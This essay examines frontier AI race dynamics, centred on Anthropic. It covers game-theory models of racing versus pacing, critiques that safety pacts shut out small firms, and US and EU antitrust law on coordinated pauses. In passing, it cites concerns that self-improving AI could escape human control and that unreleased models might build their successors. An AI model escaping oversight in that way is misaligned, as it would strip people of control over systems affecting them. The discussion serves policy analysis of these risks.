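Anthropic has more room than the $895 billion total implies. About $214 billion of the total is conditional or can be terminated under the contracts, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments.

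Pacing doesn't have to leave chips idle either, because a developer could delay training its next model and use the chips to serve existing customers or study safety. The commitments are a much stronger argument against a delay long enough for customers to leave than against a shorter one.

Public shareholders could add to the pressure to race. Before Anthropic went public, SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicted that analysts might call Anthropic slow and too safe if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot. But Anthropic's shareholders have less control than most. The company is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh a public purpose against profit, and its founders and a trust hold special classes of shares. A falling share price would still make it harder to raise the money it needs to meet its commitments.

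### The November statement against Anthropic

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its central complaint is that Anthropic warns that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, could concentrate power and escape human control, "yet races to build it first". The signatories also accuse Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that served its own interests. They conclude that it is "not a safe AI company".

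More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They include the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, as well as people who want AI to advance as fast as possible.

In its announcement, described in Constantin (2026), *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the Center said that Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills, and was presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage. If investors buy shares because they expect self-improving AI, holding it back will disappoint them. Anthropic did warn them in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

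Ten days after the statement, a spokesperson answered the company's critics in general terms in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), saying that Anthropic had tried to create a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety, and remained true to its vision. In September, after a departing researcher accused it of gambling with people's lives, the company had pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its scaling policy, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Neither answer addresses the complaint that Anthropic had weakened its scaling policy.

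The statement does not show that high stakes caused Anthropic's behavior. Its organizers blame the company's view of itself at least as much as its finances. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, described the danger as a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

### Racing toward an expected loss

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, offers one explanation of why a company might race to build something it considers dangerous. Two identical players can each launch a powerful AI at a cost of *I*. The AI works as intended with probability *s*. If it works, the player that launched first gets a prize, *P*, and the other gets nothing. If it fails, both lose *D*, whoever launched it. The first player's expected payoff is

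*s* × *P* − (1 − *s*) × *D* − *I*,

and the second player's is

−(1 − *s*) × *D*.

The expected loss from a disaster is the same in both, so it cancels out. Going first is better than going second whenever *s* × *P* > *I*, however terrible the disaster would be. But launching is better than no launch at all only when *s* × *P* > *I* + (1 − *s*) × *D*. Tan calls the range between these two conditions the suicide region:

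*I* ÷ *s* < *P* < (*I* + (1 − *s*) × *D*) ÷ *s*.

Suppose the prize is $1 trillion, a launch costs $200 billion, a disaster would cost each player $5 trillion and the AI has an 80% chance of working.

| What happens | Payoff if the AI works | Payoff in a disaster | Expected payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The player launches first | $0.8 trillion | −$5.2 trillion | −$0.4 trillion |
| Its rival launches first | 0 | −$5 trillion | −$1 trillion |
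| Nobody launches | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each player launches because it would rather lose $400 billion than $1 trillion. Both expect to lose on average, though neither thinks ruin is certain or even likely. The same happens for any prize between $250 billion and $1.5 trillion. If a disaster would cost each of them $10 trillion, the upper limit rises to $2.75 trillion and the lower limit stays the same. So Tan doubts that a small AI disaster would slow the race simply by convincing people that a large one would be terrible.

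When the loser gets nothing, the suicide region exists as long as a disaster is possible and damaging. Tan gives a different condition for its existence, which includes the size of the prize, but in this case that condition only defines the region's upper limit.

Under the earlier rule for risky shortcuts, a firm weighed a better chance of winning against a higher chance of disaster. Tan's players see no such increase in danger, because they assume the rival would otherwise launch an equally dangerous AI.

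Because the players are identical, the model doesn't show that incumbents race harder than challengers. But suppose one player also has an existing business worth *B*, which it would lose if its rival's AI worked. That player then prefers to launch first when *s* × (*P* + *B*) > *I*. In the example, an incumbent with more than $250 billion of business at risk would launch first even if the new prize were worth nothing.

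A player that believes its own AI is safer has another reason to race. If it thinks its AI has an 85% chance of working and its rival's has an 80% chance, going first reduces its expected loss from a disaster by $250 billion. That alone is more than a launch costs, and the benefit grows with the size of the disaster. Tan finds this kind of reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. They can't all have the safest AI, but one of them may, and in that case a rival going first would be worse for everyone.

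In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and signed the November statement, addresses this defense. He isn't sure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone on the grounds that others would build it less safely. But he argues that a company that does so must do everything in its power to change the circumstances that led to the choice.

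Tan's results depend on the winner taking nearly everything, which has not happened in AI so far. OpenAI still has large sales even though Anthropic has overtaken it. If the second player in the example kept 30% of the prize, the race would start at a prize of $625 billion instead of $250 billion.

The disaster must also be equally bad for a player whether that player or its rival causes it. That is plausible for a global catastrophe, but after a smaller accident, the developer responsible would face lawsuits and lose customers, perhaps to its rival, so it would have more reason to be careful. Tan also assumes that safety improves with research time, but compares the payoffs at a single moment and doesn't work out how long the players would wait before launching.

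The most important assumption is that if one player waits, the other will launch. Tan defends it by arguing that the race has already begun. Yet a player in the suicide region expects to lose money by launching, so it would wait if it were sure that its rival would too, which makes this an assurance game. In the example, it would break even by waiting instead of losing $400 billion.

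## The view that large shared stakes can make rivals hold back together

People who hope for cooperation think the leading developers could give each other the assurance that Tan's players lack, because a disaster would ruin all of them.

### Enemies with a common interest

The idea comes from the Cold War. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) argued that rivals rarely want exactly opposite things. Some outcomes are worse for both sides than others, so most conflicts involve bargaining. For example, a strike that bankrupts the employer also hurts the strikers.

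Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay first published in 1960, applied this to the United States and the Soviet Union: "We can both suffer losses, and this fact provides scope for cooperation." He didn't think cooperation required trust. Both countries had stopped testing nuclear weapons without signing an agreement, probably in part because each expected the other to resume if it did. But the arrangement was fragile, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. The United States followed within weeks.

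Schelling thought that unwritten limits had to be simple, such as no tests at all, because rivals are unlikely to arrive at the same intermediate limit without discussing it. If he was right, AI developers would find it easier to keep to a complete pause than to a slower pace, which each could interpret in its own favor.

Tan doubts that the nuclear comparison fits AI. In a nuclear standoff, a country that doesn't attack can expect to survive, so attacking becomes less attractive the more destructive a war would be. A developer that waits can't expect the same if its rival launches a dangerous AI anyway. Hope for cooperation therefore depends on whether one developer's restraint changes what the others do.

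Large developers have the most reason to want all developers to hold back. If a disaster would wipe out an industry worth $5 trillion, a firm that owns 40% of it would lose $2 trillion, and a firm that owns 1% would lose $50 billion. Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that even the larger firm bears only part of the risk it adds by moving faster.

Suppose a firm is sure that its rivals will pause. It gains *W* if it builds a powerful AI that works and loses *D* if the AI causes a disaster, which happens with probability *p*. The calculation in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* implies that the firm should pause too when

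*p* > *W* ÷ (*W* + *D*).

If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk of disaster is enough to make a developer pause. The startup in the shortcut example would gain $100 billion by winning and lose $5 billion in a disaster, so it would pause only if the risk were above 95%. Both of the $2 trillion incumbents would pause at a risk of just under 5%. One of them would lose $1 trillion if overtaken, but this doesn't change its threshold, because a rival that has paused can't overtake it. A reliable agreement to pause would therefore remove the fear of being overtaken that makes threatened incumbents race.

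Larger stakes don't always encourage restraint, though. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that above a critical market size, firms race to build artificial general intelligence even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off.

Some executives say they would hold back if others did. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who later publicly proposed pacing, said he would also prefer that but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with this exchange. Both executives described the preferences of players in an assurance game, although their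 statements did not commit them to anything.

### Two firms and a moving safety limit

In September 2026 the same two economists published a model of when pacing is worthwhile. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1, where 1 is as fast as possible. The economists measure capability in years of full-speed progress. The safety threshold, the highest capability that is safe at a given time, rises at a fixed speed *g*. If *g* is 0.5, each year of safety research makes another half-year of full-speed progress safe.

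When the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The hazard is the rate at which the disaster arrives, so a hazard of 0.10 means a risk of roughly 10% a year. The hazard may rise as the more capable firm moves further above the threshold, but it doesn't depend on the other firm's capability.

Each firm earns more as its own capability rises and less as its rival's does. Its profit grows at the rate

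α × its own speed − β × its rival's speed,

where α is larger than β. Suppose α is 0.30 and β is 0.20. If both firms race at full speed, their profits grow by 10% a year. If both start at the safety threshold and move only as fast as it does, their profits grow by 5% a year and they face no hazard.

To compare the two, the firms discount future profits at a rate *r*. For each dollar of current annual profit, pacing forever is worth

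1 ÷ (*r* − *g* × (α − β)).

Racing forever is worth

1 ÷ (*r* − (α − β) + λ),

where λ is the effective hazard. If the hazard changes during the race, λ is the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same amount. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − *g*) × (α − β).

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth that racing brings. In the example, racing raises profit growth from 5% to 10% a year, so pacing is the better choice for both firms if the hazard is at least 0.05. With a discount rate of 0.15, pacing is worth 10. Racing is also worth 10 at a hazard of 0.05, but only about 6.7 at 0.10.

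The economists compare two profiles, which are complete plans for what each firm does in every situation. In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, firms that are level with each other move with the threshold if they are at it, stop until safety catches up if they are slightly above it, and race if they are so far above it that waiting would take too long. When one firm is ahead, the other races to catch up, and the leader chooses its best response.

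| Effective hazard | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Profiles that are equilibria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.03 | 12.5 | 10 | Racing |
| 0.10 | 6.7 | 10 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.20 | 4 | 10 | Pacing |

The middle region runs from 0.05 to 0.15. Above its upper limit, (1 − *g*) × α, a leader at the threshold would slow down for a while even if its rival kept racing. If the rival never caught up, slowing down would be worth 5 to the leader. Racing is worth more than that only when the hazard is below 0.15.

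In the low region, both firms do better when both race, so they have nothing to gain from an agreement to pace. This is true even at a hazard of 0.04, where racing firms face a one-in-three chance of disaster within ten years. Racing is still worth 11.1 to each firm, compared with 10 for pacing, in a calculation that leaves out harm to everyone else.

The size of the firms makes no difference either, because doubling all their profits doubles the value of both racing and pacing. Large stakes encourage restraint in this model only when the firms already have a lot compared with what racing would add. Faster safety research also favors pacing. If *g* were 0.8 instead of 0.5, pacing would be worth more than racing at any hazard above 0.02.

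### Why rivals must be able to respond

The condition for pacing to be worth more compares a world where both firms pace with one where both race. It leaves out the possibility that one firm races while the other paces. Suppose each firm had to choose one speed at the start and keep it forever. At a hazard of 0.10, the payoffs would be:

| | B paces | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A paces** | 10, 10 | 3.3, 20 |
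| **A races** | 20, 3.3 | 6.7, 6.7 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both firms prefer joint pacing to joint racing, but each could double its payoff by racing alone.

Pacing becomes an equilibrium if each firm can see what the other is doing and respond. If B speeds up as soon as A does, A never gets ahead and ends up with 6.7 instead of 10. B's threat is believable because once A is racing, B does better by racing than by falling behind. For the same reason, both firms racing is still an equilibrium. If B will race whatever happens, A can't reduce the danger by slowing down when they are level, because B then sets the frontier. In this case, Tan is right that waiting gives no protection.

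This is the benefit of repeated interaction that Askell and colleagues described. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2005* (2005) credits Robert Aumann, who shared that year's prize with Schelling, with the first full analysis of it for games that repeat forever. Suppose two firms play the earlier prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each responds to cheating by racing in every later round. A firm that cheats gets 4 instead of 3 in that round and 1 instead of 3 in every round after it. A firm does at least as well by pacing as by cheating if it gives each round at least a third as much weight as the one before.

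Developers may give the future less weight than that if they expect one of them to win decisively soon. The mechanism can also support collusion. *Popular information*, a summary published by the Nobel Prize organization, notes that economists use the theory of repeated games to explain how competing firms work together to keep prices high.

### When the leader waits

Under the pacing profile, the follower can race without adding to the danger, because only the more capable firm's position affects the hazard. But the leader may have to slow down or stop. If the leader is at the safety threshold, it can keep moving at the threshold's speed while the follower catches up, after which both firms pace.

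Waiting costs the leader its advantage, so it has to be confident that the follower will pace after drawing level. At a hazard of 0.10, racing on is worth 6.7 to the leader whatever its lead. Waiting is worth:

| Leader's lead | Time until the follower catches up | If both then pace | If both then race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 2 years | 8.4 | 6.1 |
| 2 years | 4 years | 7.2 | 5.7 |
| 3 years | 6 years | 6.5 | 5.5 |

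The leader waits if its lead is less than about 2.7 years and it expects the follower to pace afterwards. Otherwise it races. If the follower slowed down, the leader would have to wait longer and would be less willing to do so.

Armstrong and colleagues found that a longer lead makes the leader safer, but in their model the race ends when one developer wins. In the model discussed here, the leader earns more for as long as it stays ahead. A long lead is therefore more likely to make a developer careful if the developer expects the race to end in a decisive win than if it expects decades of competition.

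In practice, a leader would also find it hard to tell whether a rival was racing to catch up or to get ahead. The economists' model, like that of Armstrong and colleagues, leaves out the danger from AI systems that trailing developers release.

### What rivals cannot see

Developers often keep their best models private for a time. The economists also modeled this case, with each firm seeing its rival's progress only when the rival releases a model, after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly races gains a lead before its rival notices, and it keeps that lead because the rival can match its speed but not exceed it.

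At a hazard of 0.10, secretly racing is worth 6.7 if there is no delay and approaches 20 as the delay grows. It becomes more attractive than pacing when the delay exceeds 5.8 years. Firms that only slightly prefer pacing can tolerate much less secrecy:

| Hazard | Longest delay at which pacing is an equilibrium |
| --- | --- |
| 0.055 | 0.5 years |
| 0.06 | 1.0 years |
| 0.08 | 3.1 years |
| 0.10 | 5.8 years |

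From 0.15 upwards, secrecy no longer matters, because racing alone is worth no more than pacing even if the rival never responds.

These delays depend on the invented numbers in the example and are probably overestimates. This version counts danger only from released models, but a developer could use an unreleased model to build its successor, and that step might be the most dangerous. The economists suggest that firms could commit to revealing their internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, work inside the company.

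In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh studied two firms that each advance at full speed until they stop for good. The danger ends when both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the point where the risk of advancing while the other stands still outweighs the gain. A firm that stops there knows its rival will follow.

If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, the first to stop loses ground and remains in danger until the other finds out. With a long enough delay, neither firm gains by stopping first, so both may keep racing until a disaster happens.

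Doubts about a rival's character have a similar effect. Suppose the risk is high enough that each firm wants to stop immediately if the other does, but each suspects that the other might be reckless and never stop. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may stop immediately or never stop. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

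Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can make matters worse. A firm that will soon get this news has less reason to stop first, since it loses little by waiting for proof. At moderate levels of trust, this can eliminate the equilibrium in which both firms stop at once, though very fast news restores it.

Both firms in the pacing model also know exactly where the safety threshold is. Barrett (2012), in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*, found that a treaty can easily coordinate countries if they know the threshold for a climate catastrophe and avoiding the catastrophe is worth much more than it costs. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be doesn't change this, but uncertainty about where the threshold lies typically makes coordination collapse. AI developers have no agreed threshold, so this is a serious weakness in the case for pacing.

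Rivals may be more willing to pause when they are uncertain whether anyone can win. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that might be able to build superintelligence and finds that moderate doubt about whether it is possible widens the range of conditions in which both would rationally pause.

### If one firm has much less to lose

The pacing model has only two firms, and adding more could change the result. In most of its results, both firms have the same profit function. The model also assumes that going faster costs them nothing, which is unrealistic, though less so for a developer that has already committed to paying for its chips. Profits in the model are always positive, but a developer with large fixed bills could go bankrupt while pacing. The model also treats the speed of safety research as fixed, so the firms can't make pacing cheaper by moving staff from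 capability work to safety.

The assumption of equal stakes matters most here. One of the economists' results covers firms whose profits respond differently to progress. Pacing lasts only if it is worth at least as much as racing to each firm, at every level of capability they would reach. Whether an agreement is possible therefore depends on the firm with the most to gain from racing relative to what it already has.

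Suppose firm B is a challenger with little existing business, so progress multiplies its profits faster. Its α is 0.42 instead of 0.30, and everything else stays the same. At a hazard of 0.10, pacing is worth 25 to B for each dollar of current profit and racing is worth 33, so B races. Firm A then does better by racing too, but it gets 6.7 instead of the 10 it would have had if both had paced. Two firms like A could pace together at any hazard above 0.05, but A and B can do so only if the hazard reaches 0.11.

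In this example, both firms would lose everything in a disaster, and B still races. A firm that expected to lose less would hold back only at an even higher hazard. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* similarly finds that a country that is behind becomes desperate when it is confident that superintelligence is possible and does not place a high value on avoiding a catastrophe.

Having more to lose can make a firm willing to pace at a lower hazard. An incumbent might have another business that earns five times as much as its AI business, isn't growing, and would also end in a disaster. At a hazard of 0.03, a firm that sells only AI prefers racing, but this incumbent prefers pacing, which is worth about $43 per dollar of AI profit, compared with about $40 for racing. The example fits Google better than Anthropic, and it fits Google only if rivals can't take its search business. The incumbent's caution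 would fade as AI supplied more of its profits.

Transparency lets firms enforce an arrangement that both already want, but it can't solve the problem when one firm prefers to race. A leader that can see its rival will race past it has no reason to wait. The effect of a high hazard also depends on which firm is ahead. A cautious leader may slow down on its own and reduce the danger for a while. If the firm with little to lose is ahead, the cautious firm can't reduce the danger by slowing down, because it doesn't set the frontier.

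## The view that safety agreements among large firms shut out small ones

In the models of pacing, a challenger with little to lose can prevent its rivals from cooperating. Critics of safety agreements worry more that cooperation would harm the challenger. They suspect that leading developers would use shared limits to protect themselves from competition, even if the dangers those developers warn about are real.

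Suspicion of safety agreements among large firms includes several separate claims. A pause might preserve the leaders' advantage, safety rules might cost small firms proportionally more, and private coordination might stop outsiders from checking what the leaders decide. Large developers might also want to spend less on competing with each other, and an agreement to do so would hurt customers even if there were no small firms to exclude.

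American and European antitrust laws reflect a similar suspicion, so an agreement to pause could be illegal even if everyone who joined it was sincere.

### The "Little Tech" agenda

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz run a venture capital firm that invests in startups. In *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024), they called bad government policies the biggest threat to technology startups, which they call "Little Tech". They argue that successful companies start small, grow powerful and then try "to pull the rope ladder up behind them". They call this regulatory capture, meaning that firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage.

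Andreessen and Horowitz say regulatory capture has produced monopolies and cartels in one market after another, and they cite America's slow productivity growth as a sign of the damage. But productivity growth has many causes, so it is weak evidence about any particular industry.

They also have money at stake. Their firm led the 2025 investment in Thinking Machines and has invested in Safe Superintelligence, Mistral and OpenAI. Masnick (2026), who edits the technology blog Techdirt, thinks the agenda never seemed sincere because Andreessen has sat on Meta's board for years. Thinking Machines was worth billions before it had released a model, so such a firm is "little" in the size of its existing business more than in the money it has.

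### Who would have to stop

Suppose a leader is a year ahead of a startup, and every developer stops work for a year. After the pause, the leader is still a year ahead and has sold the best model for an extra year. If the startup spends $50 million a month and has no product, it would need $600 million to survive the pause.

If developers instead agree not to exceed a certain level of capability, the leader has to stop there while the others catch up, as in the pacing model. Whether a pause protects the leader therefore depends on what the developers agree to stop doing.

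*Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, contains the best-known detailed proposal for a safety agreement among developers. Under the proposal, developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to develop biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones, and publishes no related research. Other developers learn about the result and do the same with their own similar models. They resume only after the danger has been analyzed, adequate safeguards have been added and agreed safety thresholds have been met.

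Under this scheme, a developer just behind the leader might have to stop because the leader's model failed a test, while one far behind could continue because its models wouldn't be similar enough. But Alaga and Schuett leave open how similar the models must be and how dangerous a capability must be. If the leaders wrote those definitions, they could make them broad enough to stop a challenger that posed little danger.

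The scheme would also be harder on developers of open-weight models. Participants would have to restrict access to similar models they had already released, which is impossible once anyone can download them. Alaga and Schuett conclude that participants shouldn't publish the weights of frontier models, though they say that publishing less advanced models is often valuable. OpenAI and Anthropic already keep the weights of their best models private, whereas Mistral and Moonshot built their reputations on publishing theirs.

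### Raising rivals' costs

A firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs more. Steven Salop and David Scheffman set out this argument in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). Selling below cost to drive out a competitor loses money at first and pays off only if the competitor leaves. Raising a competitor's costs can be profitable immediately, even if the competitor stays, because higher costs make it charge more or sell less. The dominant firm gains if the price it can charge rises by more than its average cost does.

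Suppose a large developer sells 100 million units of an AI service a year at a cost of $6 per unit. Each small developer sells 10 million units a year at a cost of $9 per unit. The price is $9, because the small developers would undercut anything higher. A new rule then requires every developer to buy a $10 million safety audit each year.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
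| Units sold | 100 million | 10 million |
| Cost per unit before the audit | $6.00 | $9.00 |
| Audit cost per unit | $0.10 | $1.00 |
| Cost per unit after the audit | $6.10 | $10.00 |

Small developers now need a price of $10 to stay in business. If the price rises to that level, the large developer collects an extra dollar per unit, while the audit costs it ten cents per unit. Its profit would increase from $300 million to $390 million if its sales didn't change, and it would still gain unless they fell by more than about a fifth.

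The American coal case *United Mine Workers v. Pennington*, which reached the Supreme Court in 1965, shows how this might work in practice. A small mining company accused the mineworkers' union and the largest mining companies of agreeing on wages that small mines couldn't afford. The large mines used more machinery and fewer workers per ton, so higher wages hurt them less.

Companies have also used safety standards to keep a rival product out. In 1980, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring wanted to stop a proposal for the National Fire Protection Association to approve plastic ones. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it at the annual meeting, where the proposal lost 394 to 390. A plastic pipe maker sued and won, and the Supreme Court upheld the result in 1988.

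The argument that safety costs shut out small firms is weaker for frontier AI than it first appears. A $10 million audit would cost about 0.06% of Anthropic's $17 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2026, and half the revenue of a firm that took in $20 million. But a firm with $20 million and no large investors couldn't train a frontier model. Safe Superintelligence has no revenue, but the audit would cost only about 0.1% of the money it has raised.

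Fixed costs are therefore a serious problem mainly for smaller developers behind the frontier, whom lawmakers can exempt. A long delay could hurt a well-funded challenger far more than any audit would.

### Decisions behind closed doors

Some people want developers to slow down but don't want a few companies to arrange it privately. One of them is Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a site where developers share open-weight models. He worried that private coordination would remove outside scrutiny.

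The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, shows how safety agreements among large firms might shut out small ones. In 2025 its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and they had an agreement to share safety information with each other. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, found very few public details about how the sharing worked. If such a group decided that a capability was too dangerous to release, outside researchers would have trouble checking whether the group was right, and a small developer would have trouble showing that its own model was safe enough.

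Cooperation can be more open than this. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025 and published the results. Shared tests can save small developers from having to write their own. Felstead suggests that developers could also share computing power for safety work, which would help smaller labs. None of these measures requires anyone to stop building models, so they give leaders less opportunity to protect their position.

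### A truce that pays

Cory Doctorow, a writer and critic of large technology companies, thinks the leading developers want protection from each other (*How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses*, 2026). In his account, customers can change chatbots so easily that when a developer spends heavily on a new model and a rival soon releases a better one, they leave before the first developer has recovered its costs. A pact to stop competing would end this, but it would be illegal, and Chinese open-weight models would keep improving. Doctorow argues that warnings about superintelligence solve both problems by giving the government a reason to permit the pact and ban the Chinese models.

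Customers seem to switch quickly, judging by the weak sales of GPT-6.2. Suppose two developers each earn $70 billion a year from existing models and spend $30 billion of it on training new ones, mostly to keep customers from leaving. Each would keep the $30 billion if both stopped training, but a developer that stopped alone would save the money and lose customers to the other.

Competitors who could profit by forming a cartel face a prisoner's dilemma, and developers considering a sincere safety pause can face the same pattern of payoffs. Antitrust law deliberately keeps ordinary competitors in this dilemma because customers benefit when they compete. A judge who knew only what two developers earned from racing and pausing couldn't tell whether their agreement was a cartel or a safety agreement.

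Doctorow also points to earlier behavior. Google pays Apple more than $20 billion a year, which he calls a bribe to stay out of search, and large technology companies once secretly agreed not to recruit each other's engineers. The hiring agreements are his strongest example, since Google, Apple and others paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit over them. He also says Google and Facebook rigged the online advertising market, but a federal judge dismissed that claim in 2022. These examples show that some of these companies might collude if they could, but not whether the warnings about AI are sincere.

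Economist Alex Tabarrok argues that regulatory capture doesn't explain a pause. A firm that wanted only to burden its competitors would prefer something like the audit rule, which costs it little, to a rule that stops work on its own next product. Collusion is a better explanation, because a joint stop could save each member money. But much of the saving would not come for years, because developers such as Anthropic have already committed to large computing bills.

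Wanting to restrict outsiders proves little about whether an agreement's members are running a cartel or sincerely pausing. Either group would want to restrict Chinese developers, the first to keep its customers and the second to prevent those developers from building what its members had agreed not to build. Better evidence would be whether the members accept limits that shrink their own lead, let outsiders verify the danger and keep competing on price.

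### Why a joint pause resembles a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American law from 1890, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits for competition against their harm to it. A few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, and a court won't consider any justification for them. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or limit output usually fall into this group.

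Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause resembles a limit on output because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products. He counts limits on development as output restrictions, and customers would have to wait longer for better models even if developers kept selling their existing ones.

Courts sometimes make exceptions to the per se rule. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court didn't apply it to college football because teams have to agree on some rules to offer the sport at all, though the Court still struck down the limits on televised games. Felstead thinks developers that relied on an independent auditor and objective tests might be able to draw an analogy to this case. The argument would be hard to win, since developers already sell AI without a safety agreement.

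Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a defense. The leading case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), which concerned a code of ethics that prohibited engineers from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, and that judges could consider only whether an agreement helped or harmed competition.

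A developer that told a court that racing was too dangerous would be making much the same argument as the engineers. It might do better to argue that an agreement improved competition. Buyers can hardly judge how safe a model is, as Askell and colleagues noted, so common tests could help them compare products. This argument is a good defense of shared testing standards but a poor defense of an agreement to stop development.

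Felstead thinks a court might be more forgiving of a carefully monitored pause because an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought anything from the developers. But a company's lawyers have to consider the cost of losing, since private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. State attorneys general can also sue even if the federal government approves of the agreement.

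### Four ways to arrange a pause

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of their scheme, which differ in what makes a developer stop. Felstead compares their legal risks.

| Version | Why a developer stops | Antitrust risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with its competitors | High, with a real chance of per se illegality |
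| Mutual auditor | A separate contract with an auditor that all of them use | Lower than for a direct agreement, but still substantial |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation | Largely removed |

Purely voluntary pausing is the weakest protection against a race, because a developer may have to stop alone. A contract between competitors would solve that problem by requiring each of them to hire a third-party tester for its models, tell the others if a model fails, and pause when necessary. But the contract's commitments, notices, inspections and penalties for cheating would also help a plaintiff prove what the competitors had agreed to.

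A shared auditor makes the agreement between developers less direct, since each signs its own contract with the auditor. But each would still promise to stop when another developer's model failed. Separate contracts don't always protect companies from antitrust liability. In 2013 a judge found that Apple had helped publishers conspire over e-book prices, although each publisher had its own contract with Apple.

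The firms in the pacing model sign nothing and only respond to what they see each other do. Courts generally don't treat such responses as an illegal agreement if each firm decides independently. But if developers arranged to show each other their unreleased work, a plaintiff could use the arrangement as evidence of an illegal agreement.

In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Felstead notes that OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing. Helping would probably require the other project's consent, which could turn a decision by one company into an agreement between competitors.

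### The first lawsuit

*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business in a federal court in California on September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei published an essay proposing that developers slow down together. The consumers accuse the companies of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want triple damages and a court order.

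The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* rely almost entirely on executives' public statements. They describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei had written that developers would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. Sam Altman then said that OpenAI didn't intend to wait for one, and its policy chief confirmed that joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun weeks earlier. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

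The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they don't need to if the per se rule applies, but they must show that there was an agreement. Several executives can support the same idea without promising each other anything, and companies can work together on safety tests without agreeing to slow down. The reported weeks of joint work therefore help the plaintiffs more than the public praise for Amodei's essay does, but only if that work included limits on development.

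Damages may also be difficult to calculate. According to Vanderpool (2026), a legal and political commentator, the plaintiffs say that a slowdown would make paid AI subscriptions less valuable. To calculate that loss, they would have to estimate how good the models would have been without the slowdown.

### Europe's mixed record

EU law is at least as direct. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and it lists limits on technical development as an example. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for an agreement with Daimler, which escaped a fine by revealing the arrangement. The three companies had technology that could clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, and they agreed not to compete on using it.

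But Article 101 allows exceptions for agreements that promote technical or economic progress, as long as consumers get a fair share of the benefits, the restrictions are necessary, and real competition remains. In 1999 the Commission used this exception to let manufacturers agree to stop making and importing their least efficient washing machines, even though they accounted for more than 90% of European sales. It estimated that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost to buyers.

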